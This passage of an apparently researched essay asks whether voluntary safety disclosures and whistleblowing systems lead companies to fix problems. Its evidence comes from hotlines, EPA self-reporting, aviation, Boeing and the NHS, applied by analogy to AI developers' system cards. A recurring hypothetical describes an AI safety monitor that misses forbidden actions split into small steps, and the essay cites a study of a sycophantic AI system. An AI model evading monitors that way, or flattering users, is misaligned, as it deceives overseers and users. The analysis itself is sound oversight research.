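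Deck and Tracy concluded in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse even when advisers have reputations to think about, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. In their experiment, advisers told clients about the value of jars of coins. Competition helps the readers of a system card less, because a regulator who distrusts one developer's account of its monitor can't get a second account of that monitor from a rival developer, as a patient can get a second opinion from another surgeon.

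These results apply to safety reports only by analogy, because disclosing a conflict of interest is different from disclosing a hazard. The clearest risk they suggest is that a company that has admitted one flaw may feel freer to overstate the rest of its safety case. An auditor could check for this by comparing system cards with the underlying test records to see whether the other claims are more exaggerated in cards that admit a flaw.

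### Voluntary action and the demand for regulation

A good reputation is worth more to a company if it also keeps regulators away. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether companies can prevent stricter regulation by restraining themselves a little. In experiments, they told voters, activists and government officials about voluntary environmental programmes that companies had joined. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. Malhotra said in a Stanford GSB article (2019) that firms may be trying to signal that they are already solving the problem, so that heavy investment in regulation looks unnecessary.

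The officials are the most important group because they could write the rules, and few of the other experiments include such people. The effect also depended on how many companies took part. The 2017 working paper reported an effect only when nearly all the companies in an industry joined, while the published article makes the more cautious claim that the effect was strongest when all of them did. Either way, a candid system card from one developer probably threatens legislation less than a pledge signed by the whole industry.

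However, two studies of practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs suggest that public support for a law requiring a change can rise when companies announce that change. People may take the announcement as a sign that the issue is serious and the change is affordable. Both results could hold if the effect depends on what the law would require. The law on cage-free eggs would require what companies had already done, whereas Malhotra and his co-authors asked about rules much stricter than the voluntary programme. If so, companies that voluntarily publish system cards could increase support for compulsory system cards while reducing support for compulsory outside testing.

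### Experiments and polls about AI

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people trust an AI developer more after it discloses a safety problem or makes a voluntary commitment. The closest experiment concerns a product. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) studied 2,610 people who used a sycophantic AI system, one that flatters its users and agrees with them too readily. Some saw no label, while others saw a label saying that the system was an AI, that it was sycophantic, or that it was sycophantic, with an explanation of the effect this could have.

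The plain AI label made no detectable difference. The labels that admitted to sycophancy lowered moral trust in the system by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect. They had little effect on how much the system's advice swayed people. Cain and his colleagues had similarly found that clients of human advisers did not discount advice enough when the adviser disclosed a bias. This is discouraging for safety reporting, because a disclosure can make people somewhat warier of a system without protecting them from its faults.

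Disclosing a weakness can also reduce trust. *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, in which individuals and organisations that disclosed their use of AI consistently lost trust because people saw what they did as less legitimate. Using AI is not a safety fault, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason not to conclude from the stealing-thunder results that honesty always helps. Owning up may well hurt people who could have kept quiet, even though it helps those who would otherwise be exposed.

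Messages about AI can also change which government policies people support. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either positive or negative accounts of AI's effect on the environment. The positive accounts lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. However, these were general claims about a technology, not a company's account of its own conduct.

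Polls suggest that AI companies start with little goodwill. In June 2026, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that only 9.1% of 1,690 American adults thought the AI rules that companies propose are designed mainly to protect the public. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a similar preference for government over private authority in a seven-country experiment in which people chose between packages of rules.

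These polls do not show that the public is immune to voluntary commitments, because they record what people prefer in the abstract, while Malhotra and his co-authors measured what happened after people heard that companies had acted. Survey results also differ on whether trust in companies affects support for regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found no significant link. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which asked people among other things whether AI developers put safety before profits, found in most of its analyses that people who trusted the companies more were less supportive of regulation. Neither survey can show whether people's trust in companies or their views on regulation came first.

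### Readers who come back

Most of these experiments gave a lay audience a single message about someone they had never heard of. The regulators, investors and researchers who read AI safety reports see many from the same few companies, and they know that these reports are partly meant to persuade. Lee's evidence suggests they should be harder to impress. A company's general reputation also depends heavily on journalists on a deadline and customers who see only a headline, and they are more like the student participants.

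Experience improves readers' judgement only if they find out when they were wrong. An investor who believes a false sales forecast learns the truth within months, but someone who accepts the two sentences in Ruth's system card may never learn about the 14 misses. That reader could go through ten such cards, growing more confident each time, without judging them any better. Professional readers therefore have an advantage mainly where an incident, a leak or an outside test later reveals what a report left out.

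Researchers could run a better experiment fairly cheaply by sending officials, investors and AI specialists a series of system cards from one invented developer. Some readers would get Ruth's two sentences, others the full miss rate with an account of the repair, and others a card that didn't mention monitoring. Half of each group would see the original memo before the final card. If readers of the two sentences trusted the developer more than readers of the card that didn't mention monitoring did, the developer would have turned the disclosure into reputational credit. If they trusted it as much as readers who also learned the full miss rate and the repair, the developer would have had no reputational reason to fix the monitor.

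## Statistical studies of hotlines, self-reporting and selective disclosure

Experiments can show how readers react to an admission, but finding out whether companies fix the faults they admit requires company records. Those records are hard to interpret because the number of reports depends on both how many problems there were and what share of them staff reported. If an organisation announces that its staff reported 40 safety problems last year, there may have been 50 problems, leaving 10 unreported, or 400, leaving 360 unreported.

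An independent inspection would give readers a rough idea of what the 40 reports mean. Say an inspector who hasn't seen the reports finds 20 problems. If staff had already reported 16 of them, they are probably reporting about 80% of all problems, so there are about 50 in total. If they had reported only two, the rate is about 10% and the total about 400. (Biologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many turn up in a second catch.) The method overstates the reporting rate if the inspector and the staff both notice mainly the obvious faults.

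A count of zero is just as ambiguous. Compliance officers told two accounting researchers, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, that many leadership teams aim for zero reports. In an article on the website of NAVEX, a company that sells hotline systems, Stubben and Welch point out that a company can easily achieve this by not telling employees about the hotline. Soltes (2018), in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, gives the example of 21st Century Fox. When critics alleged that the company had known about a television host's inappropriate conduct and ignored it, the company replied that no employee had ever reported misconduct on its anonymous hotline. It later said that the hotline had existed for more than a decade, but that the company had only recently started to "highlight" it to employees.

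### Busy hotlines and lawsuits

In the largest study of hotline use, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stubben and Welch analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded American firms. The records included how much information each report contained, how extensively managers reviewed it, how long the review took and how it ended. Stubben and Welch treated a hotline as more active if it received more reports and if the reports contained more information.

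Firms with more internal whistleblowing reports faced fewer government fines and lawsuits, and the amounts were smaller, according to a summary by U4, an anti-corruption research centre. These firms were also typically older and more profitable. Stubben and Welch (2018) concluded in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* that more reports do not necessarily mean more problems.

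That conclusion is reasonable, but they went further and claimed that a high number of reports indicates that management is trying to address problems early. Other explanations fit the same correlation. An old, profitable firm can afford good lawyers and a large compliance department, which might keep it out of court even if nobody used the hotline. Researchers can adjust for age and profit, but not for everything that makes a firm well run. A hotline may also keep complaints out of court without removing the hazard, for example if the firm only satisfies the person who complained.

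The law may explain part of the difference in fines. Soltes notes that an American company with an effective compliance system, including an anonymous hotline, could have its fine cut by as much as 95%. Every firm in the data had a hotline, but one with a busy hotline would find it easier to persuade prosecutors that its system was effective, and so could pay less for the same misconduct. This wouldn't explain why such firms also faced fewer lawsuits.

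The total number of hotline reports is also a poor guide to any particular kind of problem. Soltes cites a 2016 NAVEX report in which less than 2% of hotline reports concerned accounting, auditing or financial reporting. An AI developer's total could be mostly complaints about managers, with a handful of warnings like Ruth's.

NAVEX supplied the data for the study, so the results describe its customers. It also sponsored a podcast series in which Thomas Fox interviewed Welch about the findings (*Advantages of a Whistleblower Reporting System*). Nothing suggests that NAVEX changed the results, but it had an obvious interest in them, and other researchers can't easily check private data. Even if the correlation is sound, readers can't tell from an average across 1,000 firms whether a particular company with 40 reports has 50 problems or 400.

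### Contacting the hotlines

For *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School sent four inquiries about possible misconduct to the hotlines at each of nearly 250 firms. According to the study's 2018 version, he drew a random sample of 250 from the 685 large and medium-sized American companies that met his criteria. Experienced compliance officers helped him write realistic messages about financial manipulation, bribery, harassment and discrimination, after finding his first drafts too precise and too well formatted to pass for real reports.

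Each message asked the firm for guidance, so that a firm handling it properly would have to reply. Soltes used web forms where he could and email otherwise, sent the messages in random order over two months, and checked for an answer about two weeks after each one. He ignored automatic replies. He had planned to telephone as well, but the people who answered wrote down his reports too inconsistently. At one firm the call cut off twice, after 11 minutes and then after 13, while the operator was looking for a PIN that would let him follow up.

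A fifth of the firms had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, an email address that bounced or a link to the wrong page. But once a message got through, more than 90% of firms responded in time. Soltes concluded that the criticism from a lawyer he had quoted is, on average, overstated. The lawyer had claimed that many employers create hotlines to protect themselves from liability and never follow up.

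More worryingly, he also found that 13% of firms explicitly discouraged anonymous reports. Firms were more likely to do this if they had several recent violations or if a statistical model predicted that their internal controls were weak. When asked about a possible bribe, firms with weak predicted controls were also more likely to say, without asking for more information, that going ahead was acceptable.

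Soltes acknowledges that a company can reply quickly to a report without investigating it. He quotes an audit manager at the security company ADT, whose hotline received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year. Before 2014, nobody adequately investigated them, though ADT could truthfully have reported that its hotline was busy. More than seven calls over two years concerned one theft scheme, which cost the company over $100,000. The manager thought that acting on the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

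Soltes couldn't see what firms did after they replied, and he sent no follow-up messages because of the legal risk. The study is therefore good evidence about whether people can reach a company through its hotline, but weak evidence about whether the company fixes the problems they report. His sample also excluded small companies, which are less likely to have a compliance department. He agreed not to publish the firms' names, partly because a bad result could harm their reputations, so the firms with broken hotlines faced no public pressure to repair them.

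Soltes found that auditors and regulators did not normally check hotlines, and he recommended that the FBI contact a company's hotline before prosecutors give the company credit for having one. His test would be easy to repeat on an AI developer's public reporting channel. It would detect a dead link, but it would not show what happened to a memo like Ruth's.

Punishing misconduct may matter as much as receiving reports of it. The title of a 2023 laboratory study, *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire*, states its main warning. The researchers tested systems with mild, hesitant punishment, which they believe is usual in practice. They also worried that such systems could make a company look compliant while misconduct was common inside it.

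### Hotline figures as a reputational resource

If an active hotline is a sign of a healthy company, companies can advertise their hotline activity. NAVEX promotes this idea on the web page for its white paper *Whistleblowing & Corporate Reputation*, which has the line "Turn whistleblower data into your reputational advantage". NAVEX promises to show companies how their figures compare with those of more than 5,000 others, and which levels of hotline activity go with fewer negative headlines and lower fines. On an earlier page, for *Hotlines & Headlines*, NAVEX recommended the findings to people responsible for demonstrating the benefits of a hotline to their company.

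The page gives large figures for these benefits, but it is sales material, so it is better evidence that managers are given this advice than that the benefits are real. A manager who follows the advice will learn to value reports, which is far better than aiming for zero, but will also learn to judge the hotline partly by press coverage of the company. Bad headlines can become rarer because the company has fixed its problems or because it has kept them from journalists. A company can also easily reach a target number of reports by encouraging trivial ones. Companies outside the hotline business use such figures too, as Boeing has done with its employees' safety reports.

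Investors are an important audience for these claims, and some want more than a count. PRI, a network of investors that promotes responsible investment, advises its members to ask how a company's whistleblowing system works. It recommends that companies track how many cases they receive, how many are pending, the average time to resolve them, the conclusions and the actions taken. An investor could use these figures to distinguish a company that closed 38 of its 40 cases from one that closed three of 40. PRI warns investors not to treat the subject as a box-ticking exercise. Tim Goodman of the investment manager Federated Hermes told PRI that companies should be able to show that they act on reports.

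Most companies disclose much less. PRI cites a review by the ratings firm MSCI of 2,631 companies and other issuers. Only 10% published a whistleblowing policy that offered both anonymity and legal protection, while 76% published one without specific details of legal protection and 14% showed no sign of one. In the same research, companies with the best policies scored 35% higher on MSCI's assessment of their governance than companies with none. But a company that writes good policies may do well on both measures whether or not anyone follows them.

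Investors also cannot tell from a policy how managers will behave when a report is about somebody they like. In 2016, board members at Barclays, a British bank, received an anonymous letter about a senior employee. The chief executive, Jes Staley, considered it an unfair personal attack and asked the bank's security department to find out who wrote it. A New York regulator fined the bank $15 million, and the bank had to report to British regulators every year on how it handled whistleblowing.

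### Companies that report their own violations

Environmental regulation gives researchers better evidence, because they can compare what a company discloses with inspection and pollution records. Since 1995 the Audit Policy of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered companies the kind of discount Kaplow and Shavell analysed. If a facility finds a violation through systematic self-auditing, promptly discloses it, corrects it and takes steps to prevent another, the EPA reduces or waives the penalty. The EPA also gives a loose assurance that it won't refer the case for criminal prosecution. Repeated violations and those that caused serious harm do not qualify.

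Toffel and Short (2007) report in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* that nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003. The EPA cited the policy's record as a success. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) questioned this in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* by comparing the violations that companies disclosed with those that the EPA found in its ordinary enforcement. The typical disclosed violation was relatively minor, and disclosures were more likely than the EPA's own cases to concern a failure to file a report. This is partly because the policy's rules exclude the worst violations.

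Small admissions can still be useful if the companies making them are improving. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short tested this with facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution. They asked whether a facility's record improved after it had disclosed a violation and committed to policing itself, and whether inspectors then visited it less often. The EPA did not promise fewer inspections, but it admitted that it might give lower priority to facilities that audited themselves.

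In their 2007 draft, Toffel and Short found that these facilities' compliance records improved and that inspectors visited them less. The drop in visits makes the improvement harder to interpret. Suppose a facility has ten violations every year and each inspection finds two new ones. If inspectors cut their visits from three a year to one, the recorded violations fall from six a year to two, although nothing at the facility has changed. Toffel and Short raise the possibility that grateful inspectors also overlook more on each visit.

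*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) looked at abnormal events that released toxic pollution, a measure less dependent on inspectors. These events declined, on average, at facilities that had committed to police themselves, but the study found strong evidence of the decline only at facilities with clean past records. It found no such evidence at facilities with worse records. Inspectors did not significantly reduce their scrutiny of those facilities either, so on this evidence they were trusting the right companies.

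The published version, Toffel and Short (2011), also called *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, has a more favourable summary. It reports that firms that disclosed violations and committed to self-policing improved their compliance and environmental performance, so they seemed to deserve the lighter enforcement. The summary omits the difference between facilities with good and bad records. The average improvement is therefore better supported than the claim that only facilities with good records improved.

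This is the best evidence that not all voluntary disclosure is for show, but it doesn't prove that disclosure made the facilities cleaner. Suppose there are 100 facilities, half of them well managed. Releases fall by two a year at each well-managed facility and stay the same at the others, whether or not they disclose violations. If 40 of the well-managed facilities and ten of the others disclose, releases fall by an average of 1.6 a year at facilities that disclose and 0.4 at those that don't, even though disclosure caused none of the difference.

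An inspector deciding where to go next can use disclosure as a sign that a facility is well managed, whether or not disclosure itself reduces releases. A legislator deciding whether to make disclosure compulsory needs to know whether it reduces them. In this example, compulsory disclosure would leave releases unchanged and deprive inspectors of their best sign of good management.

### Promises that companies keep

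A disclosure can identify good companies only if bad ones find it too burdensome to copy. Toffel and Short argue that codes of conduct and most voluntary government programmes require too little of companies to do this. Regardless of their results, participants in the EPA's Performance Track programme received marketing help, including press release templates, flags and draft letters of congratulation for state governors to sign. The Audit Policy is more demanding because a company has to admit to a violation and keep auditing itself. This may explain why Toffel and Short found improvements when most of the research they reviewed found little connection between self-regulation and measurable performance.

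*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) uses data on American industrial facilities from 1993 to 2003 to examine when facilities keep their promises to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched both them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with a poor compliance history were less likely to follow through.

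The last result is a problem for regulators because threats seem to be effective at prompting disclosures. Toffel and Short's 2007 draft describes earlier findings that companies disclose violations mainly when they fear getting caught, although other research on the Audit Policy contradicts them. The EPA once sent small steel mills a letter urging them to disclose violations before it increased inspections. Some mills may have disclosed only to avoid becoming a target. If so, the letter could have produced many reports but few lasting changes. Regularly inspecting everyone in an industry may work better than warning a few, because a company can't end the inspections by making a promise.

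The size of the penalty reduction also matters. Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship (2013) summarised research on manufacturers that audited themselves and reported their own violations. Reduced penalties were associated with less pollution and fewer inspections, while complete immunity was generally associated with more of both. This fits Kaplow and Shavell's argument that a company should still pay some penalty after it reports itself. If an AI regulator forgave every hazard a developer disclosed, it might receive excellent reports while the number of hazards grew.

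### Selective disclosure in 45 countries

The EPA studies concern companies dealing with a regulator. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, studied what companies tell everyone else. They followed 4,750 public companies, in many industries and headquartered in 45 countries, from 2004 to 2007 to see which ones disclosed their environmental impacts selectively.

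A simple count of disclosures would not show whether a company had left out its most damaging impacts. A company with ten kinds of environmental impact could report the eight mildest and claim to disclose 80% of them, even if the other two caused 90% of the damage. To detect this, a researcher needs a list of the impacts that matter to each company and an estimate of the damage from each. She can then compare the share of impacts the company reported with the share of damage those impacts caused.

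Marquis and his co-authors found that more environmentally damaging companies were less likely to disclose selectively, although they have more to hide. This was particularly true in countries where they were more exposed to scrutiny and global norms. The researchers attribute this to pressure from campaigners and the public, who watch such companies more closely and expect more openness from them.

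Another possible reason, from Lyon and Maxwell's model, is that a company loses little by admitting a failure that everyone expected. Readers know that a coal-burning power company emits carbon dioxide, so leaving the emissions out of its report would fool nobody. If this is right, scrutiny works partly because readers learn from it what a report should include. It would help less with a hazard that outsiders have never heard of, like the fault in Ruth's monitor.

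The countries also differ in ways that are hard to separate from scrutiny. A country with active environmental groups may also have stricter reporting laws and a freer press, and any of these could make companies more candid. Pressure can also make companies disclose less, as Lyon and Maxwell warned, so researchers have to check that companies under scrutiny are reporting more of the damage, rather than only reporting less of everything else.

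Scrutiny was not randomly assigned in any of these environmental studies. Regulators and campaigners choose which companies to inspect or target partly based on how those companies have behaved. A regulator could get stronger evidence by selecting some facilities at random for extra inspections and comparing their disclosures and pollution with those of the rest. Until a regulator does this, the safest conclusion is that candid reporting and real improvement often occur where outsiders are watching, but there is no reliable estimate of how much the scrutiny contributes.

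Marquis (2016) suggests that disclosure programmes could save money by adapting their requirements to the conditions companies face in different countries. Programmes could presumably ask for more detail where outside scrutiny is weak. For AI developers, that detail would have to include which results matter most. If Ruth's company published 19 reassuring test results and left out a twentieth, the monitor's 14 misses, a reader who counted results would give it 95% for openness.

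## Case studies of safety reporting in aviation and health care

Case studies draw on internal documents and staff interviews, so they can show what happened to a report on its way from an employee to the public. An outsider can't see this from a company's published figures alone. Case studies can't show how often reports are handled in a particular way, however. Boeing, for example, has been studied closely largely because its aircraft had accidents, and nobody has examined a random sample of manufacturers in the same depth.

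### A reporting system that airlines don't run

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an air traffic controller near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. The pilots told their company, but there was no way to pass the warning to other airlines. Six weeks later, according to NASA (2021), a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

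The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. It received no reports in six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that nobody would use a system in which the regulator received the reports, and proposed NASA as custodian. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, with NASA running it and the FAA paying for it. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

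1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA a form, online or by post. A strip at the top carries the person's name and address.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes a serious hazard, NASA can send an alert, without identifying details, to an organisation with the authority to fix it.
3. The analysts combine reports about the same event and choose which ones to study in detail. They may telephone the reporter to clear up a point.
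4. NASA removes everything that identifies the reporter and sends back the strip as proof that the person filed a report.
5. After a final check, NASA adds the record to a public database and destroys the original report.

The reporter may later need the strip to prove when the report was sent, because the FAA treats a prompt report as a sign of a constructive attitude. The FAA can still find a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the reporter's licence if the violation was inadvertent, the reporter had no other violation in the previous five years, and the reporter delivered or mailed the report to NASA within ten days. The waiver excludes crimes, cases that show a lack of competence, and accidents, which go to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

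Several of these steps keep an airline from controlling the account. Workers write directly to NASA, so no manager or lawyer edits the report first. NASA decides whether to send an alert and writes the public record. It also removes company names (NASA, 2017), so an airline cannot cite its own entries as evidence of openness. A body like ASRS would have received Ruth's whole memo.

An airline can take credit for its own reporting scheme. According to the pilot-training website Boldmethod, airlines usually run their own Aviation Safety Action Programs, which offer staff some protection from penalties.

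Removing company names also prevents passengers from using the database to find out which airline has the most trouble. The method would be harder to copy for AI, because NASA receives more than 100,000 reports a year from a huge workforce, whereas only a few companies build the most advanced AI systems. A public record showing that a monitor misses forbidden actions when they are split into small steps might identify both the developer and Ruth. The FAA's waiver would be little use to her, because she has broken no rule and needs protection from her employer more than from a regulator.

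Like hotline counts, ASRS figures can't show how common a hazard is. Reports to NASA fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, but the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic in 2020, so the drop isn't evidence that flying became safer. A reference article, *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, warns that people often treat the database as statistically valid when it isn't. The database probably also understates deliberate rule-breaking, since the waiver doesn't cover it.

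NASA also cannot order anyone to fix a problem. By the end of 2023 it had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 alerts, about one for every 278 reports. Some alerts worked. After one in 2023, a representative of Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots might not see properly in bad weather. However, NASA chose this example to illustrate success, and its account of the alerts doesn't give the share that led to a repair.

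### Boeing's Speak Up programme

Since 2019, Boeing employees have been able to report concerns about safety, quality and compliance through Speak Up, the company's own channel. On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, came off a Boeing 737-9 as it climbed through about 14,830 feet. Seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries, according to the NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*. The NTSB's final report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), lists the circumstances of the aircraft's manufacture at Boeing among the safety issues.

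An expert panel was already examining Boeing's safety culture when the accident happened. Congress had required the review in a 2020 law, after two 737 MAX crashes. The panel held more than 250 interviews and read over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. It published its findings in February 2024 in the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*.

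Boeing asks its staff to "Seek, Speak & Listen". The panel saw the company give attention to speaking but little or none to seeking or listening. Employees distrusted the promise of anonymity in Speak Up, Boeing's reporting programme, and those who filed reports did not consistently learn the outcome. Managers could end up investigating reports from within their own reporting chain, where they had power over pay and promotion. The panel also interviewed Boeing employees whom the FAA authorises to approve designs and inspect aircraft on its behalf. Some said their leaders had begun to treat them differently or had given them new assignments they had not asked for.

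Boeing's written procedures for its safety management system followed the international and FAA frameworks, yet many employees couldn't explain what the system was for. Meyer and Rowan called this kind of gap between formal structure and actual practice decoupling. A Senate Commerce Committee statement on the findings called for safety management "not in name – but in reality".

SupplyChainBrain's *Number of Boeing Workers Reporting Safety Concerns Skyrockets in 2024* (2024) reported that, at a briefing on 15 April 2024, a Boeing vice president described a surge in the use of Speak Up. A spokeswoman put the rise at 500% for the first quarter compared with a year earlier. Two days after the briefing, Sam Salehpour, a Boeing engineer, told a Senate subcommittee that managers had ignored his concerns about gaps between fuselage sections of the 787, threatened him and moved him to another aircraft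 programme. Boeing rejected his claims about the safety of the 787. His account of being moved resembles what some of the delegated staff had told the panel.

Boeing's *2024 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2024) said that reports rose by more than 500% in the first two months of the year and called the increase "a sign of progress toward a robust reporting culture". A 500% increase means six times as many reports, but the chapter doesn't give the baseline. The only count it gives is "thousands" of submissions since 2019, and it doesn't say how many reports Boeing confirmed or what the company repaired.

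The increase has at least three other possible explanations. Boeing's spokesperson told FOX Business that the company had promoted the channel more heavily (*Boeing's tip line submissions were up 500% on the year*, 2024). AirInsight's *The Daily Boeing* (2024), a trade commentary, suggested that the accident might have prompted many concerns. Employees may also have switched channels. The expert panel found that they took most of their concerns to their managers, who did not consistently enter them into the safety system. If the campaign persuaded those employees to use Speak Up instead, the count would rise even if nobody raised an additional concern.

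Employees also reported concerns outside the company. The FAA received 126 whistleblower tips about Boeing from 5 January to the end of May 2024, compared with 11 in the whole of 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Boeing Whistleblower Tips to FAA Soar Since Door Panel Blowout* (2024). That is about 28 times the earlier monthly rate. If use of Speak Up had grown mainly because staff trusted Boeing more, fewer of them should have contacted the regulator. But the accident could have increased reporting through every channel, and 11 tips is a very small base.

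Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025) put the increase for all of 2024 at 220%, which allows a rough check on the earlier claim. Suppose employees filed 100 reports a month in 2023, or 1,200 in the year. A 220% increase makes 3,840 for 2024. At six times the old rate, January and February account for 1,200 of these, leaving 2,640 for the other ten months, or 264 a month. Reporting would therefore have fallen by more than half after February, while staying well above its 2023 level. If more reports meant a better culture, Boeing's culture would have got worse that spring. More likely, much of the surge was a reaction to the accident and the campaign, and some of it lasted.

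In 2024 Boeing tried to gain reputational credit from internal safety reports in a harmful way, by citing the number of reports as evidence of openness without showing what it had done about them. It is less clear that Boeing received much credit, since news of a sixfold rise in safety complaints can easily alarm people, however the company explains it.

By 2025 Boeing had a better claim to credit. It said that employees could now follow the status of their reports and that it no longer assigned a report to the direct manager of the person who filed it. These changes answer two of the panel's main criticisms. In September 2024 the FAA had agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations and said it was tracking their completion (FAA, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, 2024). Boeing also let employees see data on the outcomes of Speak Up reports,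 but left those outcomes out of its public account of the channel.

The surveys of delegated staff are more informative than the number of reports, because an outside company runs them and they measure a share of a known group. The share who said they had experienced interference in the past year fell from 13.9% in 2022 to 12.1% in 2023 and 8.9% in 2024. About two-thirds of more than 900 employees answered the latest survey, so 8.9% is roughly 54 people.

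The 2022 survey also found that 24.1% of respondents were worried about retaliation for reporting concerns, according to Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2023* (2023). Boeing's accounts of the 2023 and 2024 surveys include the falling figure for interference but no figure for fear of retaliation. The later surveys may have omitted the question, but readers can't tell whether that fear has declined.

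The FAA's enforcement record provides some evidence that doesn't depend on Boeing. Fortune (2024) reported that the agency had 16 enforcement cases pending against the company in August 2024, half of them opened since the accident. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed one of the delegated staff to approve a 737 that did not meet standards so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. Enforcement cases are also ambiguous evidence, because a regulator under pressure after an accident will look harder for violations.

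Boeing's more recent publications are upbeat but give little information about Speak Up. *Employee pride rebounds with more work to do* (2026) reported that 79% of employees were proud to work at Boeing and acknowledged that employees wanted leaders to listen and take action. It did not report how many felt able to raise a concern. In July, Boeing (2026) published detailed figures for its separate ethics line. In the year to October 2025, the line received 4,624 requests for an investigation, of which 3,324 contained enough information to investigate, and Boeing reported substantiating 42%. The same document's page on aerospace safety mentions Speak Up but gives no such figures. Boeing could presumably publish outcomes for complaints about aircraft as well.

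### Guardians and candour in the NHS

England's National Health Service (NHS) has tried to improve both speaking up and listening by putting a dedicated person in each hospital organisation, or trust. ACCA's *Effective speak-up arrangements for whistle-blowers* (2016) recounts how disclosures to the media helped bring about a public inquiry into poor care at Mid Staffordshire, and how further whistleblower cases led to the Freedom to Speak Up Review of 2015. Robert Francis, the lawyer who led the inquiry and the review, recommended the role that became the Freedom to Speak Up Guardian. A guardian hears concerns from staff, passes them to someone who can act, and checks that the person who raised them gets an answer.

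The guardian usually works for the trust. A determined guardian can make a concern hard to ignore, but managers decide what to do about it. One advantage over Boeing's channel is that the trust doesn't control the figures. A separate National Guardian's Office collected and published them, and counted more than 30,000 cases in 2023–24, though these totals are ambiguous in the same way as any hotline count.

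The NHS Staff Survey is more revealing because it covers staff who never raised a concern as well as those who did. In 2023 about 62% of staff said they felt safe to speak up about anything that concerned them, but only about 50% were confident that their organisation would address the concern. At least about 12% therefore felt safe to speak up but were not confident that their organisation would act. The survey measures staff confidence rather than whether problems were fixed, and some staff may wrongly doubt a trust that does act on concerns.

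Inquiries can establish what happened to a particular warning. The Gosport Independent Panel, which reported in 2018 on deaths at a hospital in southern England, found that nurses had raised concerns in 1991 about the use of strong painkillers. Managers met to discuss the concerns, but the practice continued. The panel concluded that opioids given without medical justification had shortened the lives of more than 450 patients. The hospital could truthfully have said that it had heard the nurses, just as Ruth's company could truthfully claim to have "reviewed" her concern. These events took place long before any trust had a guardian, so they help explain why the role exists but can't show how well it works.

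The statutory duty of candour, which has applied to NHS trusts since November 2014, covers what a provider tells the patient. When something goes wrong with a patient's care and causes death, serious or moderate harm, or prolonged psychological harm, the trust must tell the patient or the family what it knows and apologise. It must also explain what further enquiries it will make and confirm all this in writing.

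This duty leaves less room for selective disclosure than a public report does, because the patient was there and may notice if the trust leaves something out. The trust also gets little public credit for a private conversation that the law required. However, the trust's own staff judge whether an incident was serious enough to trigger the duty. The duty also generally does not cover hazards that have not yet harmed anyone, such as the one Ruth's memo describes.

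### How organisations respond to the people who speak

Official inquiries concentrate on disasters, so they provide little evidence of how speak-up channels work from day to day. Wim Vandekerckhove, Marianna Fotaki, Kate Kenny and their colleagues studied this for ACCA, an accountancy body. They interviewed 26 people who ran or oversaw the channels at an NHS trust, a bank, an engineering company and a government in South East Asia. They also spoke to six outside advisers and operators, and drew on 56 earlier interviews with whistleblowers.

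An interview study found that encouraging staff to speak up without a reliable system for responding is likely to harm both the staff and the organisation. When employees see no response, they conclude that speaking up is futile and risky, and gradually stop. Some interviewees knew of many organisations where managers still concentrated on encouraging staff to speak up. Eight years later, the expert panel found much the same imbalance at Boeing.

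The engineering company's experience also complicates Boeing's interpretation of its numbers. The company rebuilt its reporting channels after a bribery scandal. At first, employees mostly used a web page to ask whether something was allowed. Later, more of them used the hotline, and over time, in most regions, they increasingly raised concerns openly and directly. When employees do this, hotline reports could fall because trust has grown.

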